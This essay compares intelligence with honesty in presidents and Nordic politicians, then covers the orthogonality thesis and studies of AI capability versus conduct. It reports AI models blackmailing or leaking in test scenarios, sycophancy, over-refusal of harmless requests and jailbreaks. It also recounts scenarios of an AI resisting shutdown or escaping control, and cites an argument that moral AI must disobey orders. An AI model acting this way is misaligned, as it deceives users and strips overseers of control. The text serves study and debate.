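In his remark about AI, Trump treats a president's intelligence as a safeguard. If a president were the only control on a powerful technology, his honesty and restraint would matter at least as much as his intelligence, and a high IQ is poor evidence that he has them.

### Intelligence in other leaders

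Research on living leaders avoids some of these problems because the leaders can take an intelligence test. Simonton cites a meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) that pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership after correcting for range restriction. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two random people would be the better leader about 59% of the time.

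The correlation should be lower among people who have already reached high office. If presidents' IQs vary half as much as everyone else's, a correlation of 0.27 in the general population would shrink to about 0.14 among presidents. Simonton's figures of 0.31 to 0.35 are higher, possibly because admiration for successful presidents has inflated them. The difference could also be due to chance, since 0.14 is well within the margin of error.

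Very high intelligence may even become a drawback. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) reported that more intelligence improves how people perceive leaders' behaviour, but only up to a point. One possible reason is that followers find it hard to understand someone who thinks very differently from them. Simonton found no such limit for presidents' greatness, which kept rising with Intellectual Brilliance. But he also found that highly intelligent presidents were much less likely to win by a landslide, so voters may be less impressed by brilliance than historians are.

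In his 2018 paper, Simonton was frustrated that readers had fixed on the IQ column of his table. John Quincy Adams has the highest IQ in the table, but historians usually rate him only slightly above average as a president, and they usually place Jefferson, whose estimates are lower, in the top four. Simonton concluded that choosing heads of state by their supposed IQs would achieve nothing useful.

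He would prefer voters to look for Intellectual Brilliance, which has a better record with past presidents but would be difficult to use in an election. His raters worked from anonymous profiles that reflected the settled opinion of historians, whereas voters know whom they are judging and usually have a favourite already.

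## Swedish and Finnish politicians who took a military test

Thousands of politicians in Sweden and Finland took an intelligence test as conscripts, before they had careers, alongside most other men their age. The IQs given for American presidents, by contrast, are mostly guesses based on biographies.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the military test scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 to lists of everyone who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament from 1982 to 2010. About 90% of men born in those years went through the enlistment procedure. Three-quarters of those tested were 18 and nearly all the rest were 19, so neither university nor political experience could have affected their scores. They also had a reason to try, because better results led to more rewarding military placements.

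The scores are free of the halo effect that biases ratings of presidents and monarchs, since nobody knew which 18-year-olds would become famous. The records also cover men who ran and lost, men in other demanding jobs, and the politicians' brothers.

### How the Swedish politicians scored

The intelligence test covers verbal, numerical, spatial and technical problems, and the army reports the result on a scale from 1 to 9. The table converts the averages to IQ points, taking the average for all men as 100. Mayors here are the full-time politicians who head municipal boards.

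| Group | Average test score | Gap from all men | Approximate IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | | 100 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 0.26 SD | 104 |
| Elected councillors | 6.0 | 0.47 SD | 107 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 0.68 SD | 110 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 0.84 SD | 113 |

Average scores rise with each higher level of political office, but the groups overlap a lot. If politicians' scores spread as widely as other men's, about a third of councillors and a fifth of members of parliament would score below the average man. A randomly chosen member of parliament would outscore a randomly chosen man about 72% of the time.

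Members of parliament score lower than people in other elite professions. In 2011, they averaged 6.4 on the test, compared with 6.8 for lawyers and judges, 7.0 for university economists and 7.4 for doctors. The gap between members of parliament and doctors is about 8 IQ points. Mayors had the same average as the heads of companies with 25 to 249 employees.

Politicians do better on a second measure, the leadership score. Psychologists interviewed the men who scored at least 5 on the intelligence test and rated their suitability for military leadership from 1 to 9. Members of parliament averaged 6.6 in 2011, slightly above doctors at 6.5 and well above economists at 5.9.

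The leadership and intelligence scores correlate at only 0.34, so the more intelligent of two men would also have the higher leadership score about 61% of the time. Leaving out the low scorers probably weakened the correlation by restricting the range of scores. But the psychologists saw each man's test result before they interviewed him, which may have strengthened the correlation by making them more generous to men with good results.

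The leadership score combines social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability, which cover things like having friends, taking responsibility, persevering and coping with stress. It doesn't measure moral character, so a dishonest person who is sociable, persistent and calm could score very well.

### Politicians and their brothers

Rich or well-connected families might give their sons both better test scores and an easier route into politics. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their brothers. The gap between politicians and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population on the intelligence test, and 78% as large on the leadership score. For councillors, who scored 7 IQ points above the population, that implies a gap of about 5 points with their brothers.

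The fathers' earnings also suggest that the politicians did not come mainly from privileged families. Councillors' fathers had earned almost exactly the average for men of their age, and the fathers of members of parliament were only moderately better off, at about the 60th percentile. Councillors from poorer families stood out from men with the same background by 0.50 SD, compared with 0.39 SD for councillors from richer families.

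Brothers also differ in personality, so the results don't show that intelligence by itself gets people elected. But they do count against economists' theory that politics attracts less able people because they have less to lose by giving up other work. Swedish politicians had earned more than average before they took office. Parties seem to contribute to the pattern by promoting able people, since candidates at the top of their lists had higher scores than those further down.

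### Personality tests in Finland

Swedish parties largely decide which of their candidates get seats, because few politicians win seats through personal votes. In Finnish municipal elections, parties nominate the candidates, and each voter writes down the number of one candidate. The candidates with the most votes in each party take its seats.

*Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) studied men who ran in six of these elections between 1996 and 2017. The Finnish army gives every conscript three ability tests of 40 questions each, and the data cover about 80% of men. The verbal test covers word meanings and the relations between words. The arithmetic test includes number series and short problems, and in the visuospatial test conscripts complete patterns.

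The conscripts also agreed or disagreed with 218 statements about themselves, and the army uses their answers to score eight personality traits. The trait closest to honesty is dutifulness, which is how far a person follows social norms and thinks them important. One topic covered is whether the conscript would return the extra money if a shop gave him too much change.

The table shows how far politicians' averages were from other men's. The figures for members of parliament are approximate conversions from the raw scores and come from a smaller sample covering the 2007, 2011 and 2015 elections.

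| Test or trait | Elected councillors | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | | |
| Verbal | +0.35 SD | +0.74 SD |
| Arithmetic | +0.33 SD | +0.67 SD |
| Visuospatial | +0.12 SD | +0.25 SD |
| **Personality** | | |
| Leadership motivation | +0.44 SD | +1.13 SD |
| Dutifulness | +0.41 SD | +0.93 SD |
| Achievement striving | +0.36 SD | +0.88 SD |
| Activity and energy | +0.34 SD | +0.66 SD |
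| Sociability | +0.31 SD | +0.82 SD |
| Self-confidence | +0.21 SD | +0.56 SD |
| Deliberation (planning ahead) | +0.17 SD | +0.35 SD |

The eighth trait, masculinity, measures whether a man has traditionally masculine interests, and politicians hardly differed from other men on it.

Losing candidates were also 0.25 SD more dutiful than the population, and winners were 0.16 SD more dutiful than losers. So the gap arises partly when people decide to run and parties accept them, and partly when voters choose. Voters may be able to judge a local candidate's honesty better than one might expect, since about half of them said in a survey about the 2017 election that they knew their candidate personally.

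Jokela and colleagues conclude that Finland's politicians are more honest than the general population. The evidence is what the men wrote about themselves, usually at about 18. The army also used the tests to choose future officers, so ambitious conscripts had a reason to present themselves as dutiful, and they may have been more likely to enter politics later.

The test includes a "lie score" meant to detect people who describe themselves too favourably. Elected councillors averaged 6.5 on it and the population 6.2, which is less than a tenth of an SD apart. Crude exaggeration is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though careful exaggeration may not raise the score. Even sincere answers may be poor evidence of honest behaviour, and self-descriptions did not predict honesty in the Jerusalem die-roll experiment.

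Councillors were also similar to other people with good jobs. Their average dutifulness score was 12.4, the same as managers', compared with 9.8 for craft workers and 13.2 for men with graduate degrees. Members of parliament scored higher than all of these groups, with an average of 14.3.

### Intelligence doesn't explain the dutifulness gap

It is tempting to read these results as evidence that choosing intelligent politicians also brings in honest ones. A simple calculation shows why this can't be the main explanation. If parties and voters had selected on intelligence alone, any gap in dutifulness would be a side effect, with an expected size of

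dutifulness gap = *r* × intelligence gap

where *r* is the correlation between intelligence and dutifulness and both gaps are in SDs. With councillors' verbal advantage of 0.35 SD as the intelligence gap and a correlation of 0.2, the expected gap in dutifulness is only 0.07 SD. The actual gap was 0.41 SD. Since this is larger than the verbal gap itself, even a perfect correlation couldn't produce it.

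Something other than intelligence must therefore have favoured dutiful men. Jokela and colleagues' regressions support this, because dutifulness still predicts a political career when ability and the other traits are held constant. About 1.8% of eligible people ran for their council in 2017. Each extra SD of dutifulness was associated with about a 0.25 percentage point higher chance of running, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 points for arithmetic. Among men who ran, about a quarter of whom won, each extra SD of dutifulness was associated with a 2 to 3 point higher chance of winning.

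Dutiful people may be more willing to serve. Most councillors in both countries keep their ordinary jobs and earn little from politics, so the work appeals to people who feel they owe something to their community. Finnish parties accept most people who want to run, but local party activists told the researchers that someone with a criminal record might be left out.

If parties screen for both ability and decency, a country's politicians can be cleverer and more honest than average even if the two qualities are unrelated. Screening would also make it hard to tell whether test scores and convictions are related among politicians. Conscripts with higher scores have fewer convictions, but a party that rejects convicted candidates removes many of the men needed to check whether the same is true in politics.

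### Ability and conduct in office

The conscription scores, often recorded decades before the politicians held power, describe who gets chosen for office. Finding out how high-scoring politicians behave requires a record of what they did once there.

Jokela and colleagues assessed municipal finances by counting how many of the Finnish government's six warning signs of financial trouble each municipality avoided. The signs include a budget deficit, high debt and an unusually high tax rate. Municipalities avoided 4.7 of the six on average, and those whose councillors had higher verbal and arithmetic scores avoided slightly more. But prosperous towns may have both healthy finances and abler candidates, so this doesn't show that abler councillors improved the finances.

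To separate the two, the researchers used close races between candidates of the same party, where a few votes decide who gets the last seat. Suppose two candidates are nearly tied for one seat and only one has an above-average verbal score. If chance decides the race, the expected number of high scorers elected is 0.5. The council then has half a high scorer more than expected if the high scorer wins, and half a high scorer fewer if he loses. Adding up these differences across parties gives a change in the council's ability that is unrelated to the town's prosperity.

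The table shows the estimated effect of one extra high scorer on a council with 27 members, the median size. It uses the broadest definition of a close race for which the main results are reported.

| What the extra councillor scores high on | Change in warning signs avoided | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal ability | +0.12 | −0.14 to 0.38 |
| Arithmetic ability | +0.14 | −0.10 to 0.38 |
| Leadership motivation | +0.31 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
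| Dutifulness | +0.06 | −0.18 to 0.30 |

Only leadership motivation had a statistically significant effect. The intervals for the other three are wide, so intelligence and dutifulness could each have a useful effect or none. The researchers also lacked scores for some candidates, which biases all the estimates towards zero.

Meriläinen (2022) had already used close elections in *Political Selection and Economic Policy*, and found that electing more "competent" politicians improved municipal finances without shrinking the public sector. Competence here means earning more than politicians who are similar in other observable ways. This is probably a weak stand-in for intelligence. In Sweden, a similar measure of earning power correlates with the intelligence test at only 0.17, so of two men picked at random, the one with more earning power would also be the more intelligent about 55% of the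 time. Meriläinen also found suggestive evidence that councillors with university degrees increased public spending without harming municipal finances. Schooling is a better stand-in, with a correlation of 0.51 in Sweden, but it also reflects opportunity and effort.

A council can avoid all six financial warning signs while giving contracts to its members' friends. Debt may also have causes unrelated to dishonesty, such as the closure of a large employer. Some of the warning signs involve political choices, since voters may prefer high taxes and good schools.

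Corruption cases, convictions and private generosity would be closer to what people mean by character. BI Norwegian Business School's *The Dynamics of Political Selection* lists a 2024 paper by Rune Sørensen that uses charitable giving to study whether politicians are more generous. Donations measure what people do rather than how they describe themselves, although richer people can afford to give more. Norway also tested its conscripts, so researchers could in principle link donations to test scores and check whether higher-scoring politicians give more than lower-scoring ones with the same income. The study would need to include local councillors, because there are too few members of parliament to detect a weak relationship.

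### Women, immigrants and other countries

Women didn't take the conscription tests, and they make up 42% of Sweden's members of parliament in the data and 35% of Finland's elected councillors. Swedish women in politics exceed other women in earning power by at least as much as male politicians exceed other men. Finnish women in politics have more education and higher incomes than women in general. These are the same kinds of indirect measures as before, and they don't measure honesty.

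Men who immigrated as adults are also missing. The Finnish scores go back only to 1982, so the oldest men with scores were in their early thirties at the 1996 election and their early forties at the 2007 one. The Finnish results therefore describe younger politicians better than senior ones.

Sweden and Finland are also stable, well-governed democracies, and selection may work differently elsewhere. Jokela and colleagues point out that when candidates compete for personal votes, elections can reward favours and corruption, which might attract dishonest people. Finland holds such elections and still gets politicians who describe themselves as dutiful, perhaps because its councillors have few chances to get rich from office. Where politicians can reliably do so, office may attract people who are just as able but much less scrupulous.

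## The argument that intelligence and goals are independent

Research on conscripts, voters and politicians can't show whether a very intelligent machine would behave well. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI start from the idea that intelligence puts almost no limit on what an agent wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, on which a point can have any combination of values. Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a step towards something else, as money is for most people.

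The standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is right, such a machine could be far better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, and use all those abilities to make paperclips.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be very skilled at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

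The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. Armstrong sets such cases aside and defends the thesis for all others.

### Hume's argument and the planner

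The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. The belief that a bridge is about to collapse keeps people off it only if they want to stay alive. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about what people call good, without wanting anything new.

Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate people by themselves. An agent might still have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

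A more direct argument comes from how engineers can design a planner. In decision theory, an agent rates each possible action by its expected utility:

*EU*(action) = Σ *P*(outcome | action) × *U*(outcome)

*P* is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action, and *U* is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose a machine running a factory can use a fast method, which makes 1,500 paperclips but has a 10% chance of injuring a worker, or a safe method, which makes 1,000 and injures nobody. If *U* counts only paperclips, the machine picks the fast method. If *U* also subtracts 10,000 paperclips for an injury, the fast method scores 1,500 − 0.1 × 10,000 = 500, and the machine picks the safe one, which scores 1,000. A more intelligent machine might estimate the 10% more accurately or find a third method, but knowing more about factories would not determine whether an injury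 should count for 10,000 paperclips or for nothing.

Armstrong admits that this makes the thesis trivially true for machines of this design, and that many systems, including neural networks and people, have no separate *U* to replace. For those systems he offers another argument, based on an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions accurately. Someone could connect an Oracle to a machine that had ordinary human ability and any goal at all. The machine would ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore explain why nobody could build an Oracle, or why it would stop working when its user had bad aims.

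This is a good argument that such agents are possible. Human experts already give accurate advice to people with all sorts of aims, and it is hard to see why greater accuracy would change that.

### What could exist and what probably will

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is making paperclips could be possible and still be very unlikely, just as an Olympic sprinter could smoke forty cigarettes a day but few probably do. How likely a goal is depends on who builds the machine, how they train it and what they are trying to achieve.

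Bostrom makes this distinction in a footnote, explaining that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. But he also writes that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with human-like values. That is a claim about likelihood, and it needs separate evidence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the wording in both Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers blurs the two claims, and that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

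Armstrong expects real designers to aim at a small range of goals, so he thinks the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also interprets the thesis modestly, to mean that successfully training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare. Its makers therefore shouldn't be extremely confident that it does before they release it.

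Many objections to the thesis are arguments that intelligent machines will *probably* have decent goals. The thesis would still be true if they were all correct, although the danger from such machines would be smaller.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

One objection threatens the thesis itself. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, as mathematical truths seem to, then a mind that is better than us at discovering every other kind of truth should discover these too. And someone who fully understands that an act is wrong surely has some motive not to do it. A superintelligence would then be good because it was intelligent. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, arguing that if there are objective values, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to, and will be obliged to disobey orders that conflict with them.

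In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that this argument needs three things to be true together, a combination he calls a "tall order". Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel the agent to act on them.

Philosophers disagree about these conditions. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics favoured moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so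 the actual share is probably lower.

Internalism also gives less protection than it seems. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), it requires only that a sincere moral judgement come with "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. A machine could have a minimal motive to spare people and a much stronger one to make paperclips.

Dung argues that even a stronger internalism wouldn't help, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might write excellent papers and have no inclination to behave well, but will say that he doesn't really judge anything to be wrong and only uses the words. An internalist could say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, but denying that it had made a genuine moral judgement would not have prevented the deaths.

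A superintelligence probably would not need genuine moral judgement, though a defender of the objection could argue that it would. To deal with people successfully, it would have to predict what they consider wrong and how they will react, but it could do this without sharing their view.

If all three of Häggström's conditions held at full strength, the paperclip maximiser would be impossible and the thesis would be false, but we still might not be safe. Häggström recalls a scenario in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine would replace us with something that felt more of it.

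### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the narrow kind that Bostrom describes. They object to using the thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. That argument also assumes that machines will become intelligent enough to escape human control, and they say this assumption relies on a general intelligence like ours, only greater. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a superintelligence with our abilities and more should be able to ask this too.

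Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a machine built to win at the board game Go. In the frightening stories, it realises that it could bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To realise these things, it must think about the world beyond the board. Yet it never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that its thinking would stop there.

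Häggström replies that the machine could have that thought and still reject it. It can only judge whether another goal is better by the standard of its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would normally keep the goal it had. In a summary of his own paper, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win, since switching his loyalty to the other side would be a bad way to achieve that.

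There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximiser to start caring about ecosystems. It will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser obeys, and destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximiser's best way to get paperclips is to change its goal. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it.

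Häggström's reply works well for a machine with one precise and stable goal. He admits that the reply is partly circular, because part of the dispute is whether a superintelligence can have such a goal. People do change their aims after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that this is because we don't clearly know our final goals. Dung suggests that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise.

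If advanced AI systems turn out to have vague and conflicting goals, as people do, reflection could change them a great deal, but it wouldn't necessarily make them kinder. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates what an AI wants from what it wants to want. Both could be strange, so an AI that revised its goals could replace one strange goal with another.

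### Goals that might not survive learning

Other critics doubt that a machine with just any goal could become highly intelligent. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests may depend on each other. According to Dung, Railton's case draws partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, engineers who removed a machine's moral sensitivity might damage the rest of its reasoning. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that intelligence and values can't be separated, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive.

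Railton's argument is about what will usually happen, and it doesn't rule out a wicked superintelligence. The evolutionary argument may show that every intelligent creature values something, but a wolf's learning depends on its needs as much as a sheepdog's does. To conclude that intelligence tends to bring decency, we would need a reason to think that learning favours values we approve of.

Existing AI systems provide some evidence against a close link between learning and good goals. In reinforcement learning, engineers give a system a numerical reward for certain results, and it learns behaviour that increases the reward. Dung notes that this works for a very wide range of rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether engineers could also use any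 reward they liked to train a system to be competent across the whole range of real-world tasks. If they couldn't, the thesis would need more exceptions than Armstrong allows.

*Architectural Wisdom*, a defence from 2026, separates intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, from wisdom, the ability to question whether the goal is worth pursuing. The distinction is useful, but it can't refute Railton. Defining the two separately doesn't show whether a system can have a great deal of one without the other, which depends on how minds develop.

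The truth could also lie between "almost any goal" and "only the right one". Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, imagines an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the AI learns and reflects. The goal might settle only at a limited number of points, some good for us and some terrible. Designers would then have to start the system close enough to a good point.

Armstrong doubts that machines' goals would converge on a small set. For that to happen, every designer with unusual aims would have to fail to stop their machines' goals from drifting, despite trying hard. He also quotes a commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

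### Using human evidence on both sides

People cite human examples both for and against the idea that smarter machines would be more ethical. In *Golden rule and AGI*, the blogger fchaubard cites research linking higher ability to altruism and suggests that smarter beings discover that kindness is the best policy. Armstrong opens his paper with eminent scientists ranging from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. He takes this as a hint that high intelligence has little influence on ethics.

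Armstrong's examples, like the Nuremberg defendants, show that highly intelligent people can do terrible things, but not how often they do. If the correlation between IQ and honesty were again 0.2, about 11 in every 1,000 people with an IQ of 145 would be among the least honest 5% of the population, compared with 50 in every 1,000 people overall. A country with tens of thousands of people at that IQ would have hundreds in this least honest group, more than enough for a list like Armstrong's, even though high scorers would be much more honest on average.

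In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks it would normally take some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that degree. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and helped to end slavery. He also calls the Second World War a test of the orthogonality thesis, and counts the result against it because the more moral side attracted the better scientists and won. In his view, most academics who became Nazis were second-rate, and the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions.

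The war is a poor test of whether intelligent people choose the more moral side. Many of the scientists who left were Jews whom the Nazis had driven out of their posts, so they weren't making that choice. The winners also included Stalin's Soviet Union. Armstrong's list of wicked scientists has two more Nazis, the distinguished mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Philipp Lenard.

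Aaronson's point about education is stronger, but it may depend on what people care about before they are educated. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* is that knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. Someone who already cares about strangers can learn that slavery is worse than he thought, whereas a machine that cared only about paperclips would learn the same facts and use them, if at all, to make paperclips.

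The correlations between intelligence and good behaviour come entirely from studies of people, who have much in common. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Nearly everyone in the Nordic registers had some capacity for sympathy and shame, grew up in somebody's care and could go to prison. Studies of people therefore can't show what intelligence does without these influences.

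These shared conditions seem to matter. In the Norwegian model of theft, able teenagers stay honest because they have careers to lose, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, high scorers cooperated more than others only when games were long. A machine with no career to lose and no further need of its partners would lack both these reasons to behave well, and greater foresight would help it see when it could safely cheat. Even among people, intelligence can have opposite effects in different circumstances, as it seems to have had on the economic views of rich and poor Swedish twins.

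Today's language models are a harder case than the paperclip maximiser, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Aaronson points out that it isn't clear what ChatGPT's goal is, and that future systems may have several partial goals that can change. Some of the human link between understanding and decency might carry over from the text. But *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns that an AI can have a concept of goodness without that concept guiding its behaviour. Researchers have to test the models themselves to find out whether more capable ones behave better.

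## Capability and conduct in AI models

Researchers can ask whether AI models that score high on general ability also behave well, as psychologists have long asked about people. The answer depends heavily on the kind of test. More capable models are much better at recognising what people consider right, but they don't consistently behave better, and the company that trained a model seems to matter at least as much as the model's ability.

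### What corresponds to *g*

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for AI models, such as science questions or programming problems. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on the subtests of an IQ test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one field is a good guide to its rank in another.

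The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a single score based on results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took more than one, and models score higher for doing well on the harder ones. This makes it possible to compare old and new models even when the old benchmarks have become too easy to separate today's models.

The index is the closest thing AI has to *g*, but the correlations between benchmarks behind it come partly from progress over time. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises those correlations. Psychologists would get a similar effect if they calculated *g* from a sample that ranged from toddlers to adults.

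Researchers also disagree about how many abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single general factor and another that found three, and attributes this mainly to the different models and benchmarks the studies covered. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one dominant dimension and a smaller second one, named after Anthropic's Claude models.

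The index sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so its scores look like IQs but aren't. An IQ ranks a person among people of the same age, and a chatbot has no age group. Giving a chatbot a human IQ test and using the human scoring tables wouldn't help much. The tables work for people because someone who does well on a few subtests can usually do many other things well, but models fail at some tasks that almost anyone finds trivial. The test questions may also have been in a model's training data.

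The index shares one limitation with IQ. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions for both, so a 15-point gain needn't be the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether AI safety tests measured anything other than ability. From 26 chat models' scores on a dozen capability benchmarks, they calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated this score with the models' ranks on safety benchmarks, all marked so that higher is better.

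| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises what people consider right and wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Doesn't guess from stereotypes | −0.37 |
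| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to general ability as ordinary ability tests are. Ren and colleagues call presenting gains in ability as gains in safety "safetywashing". ETHICS has the same weakness as the written tests of moral knowledge that Hartshorne and May gave to schoolchildren, because a person can know the right answer and still cheat.

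More capable models did worse on the behaviour tests at the bottom of the table. The correlation for sycophancy was −0.67, which means that the more capable of two randomly chosen models would be the more sycophantic about three-quarters of the time. The correlation of −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI is less alarming than it looks, because the models' scores differed little. Another limitation is that all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

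Later research with more tests and newer models supports the main point. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or may just be reasoning badly.

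Desai and colleagues found the same problem with tests of ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour, which were more closely linked to capability than to one another. On refusal tests, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score can reflect excessive caution rather than good judgement.

Tests meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked models quite differently. The scoring method could affect the rankings more than the subject of the test did, and tests that used another AI model as the judge tended to produce similar rankings whatever they measured. Researchers therefore have no general score for good conduct to compare with the general score for ability. Any correlation between ability and conduct depends on which kind of conduct they measure, as it does with people.

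### Do abler models behave better?

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, five independent researchers (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour more directly. They measured models' ability with one set of questions on general knowledge and another on graduate-level science, then created fictional scenarios where the models could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. The researchers also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, and gave the models ordinary retail tasks. After seeing the first results, they added about twenty models.

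| Outcome | Correlation with ability, first 20 or 21 models | All 40 or 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | 0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Ability predicted useful work fairly well, but it didn't consistently predict good conduct. The changes between the two columns could be due to chance, and a small sample had already misled the researchers once. Two safety tests seemed to conflict among their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

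A model's developer made a bigger difference than its ability. After adjusting for ability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in ranks on the blackmail and leaking test, and more than half on the jailbreak test. These shares are rough because each company contributed only a few models, but they fit the idea that conduct depends largely on how a company trains its models.

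*PropensityBench* (2025) also reports a weak correlation, about 0.10, between models' safe behaviour and a popular rating of their general quality. At that level, the better-rated of two random models would also be the safer one about 53% of the time.

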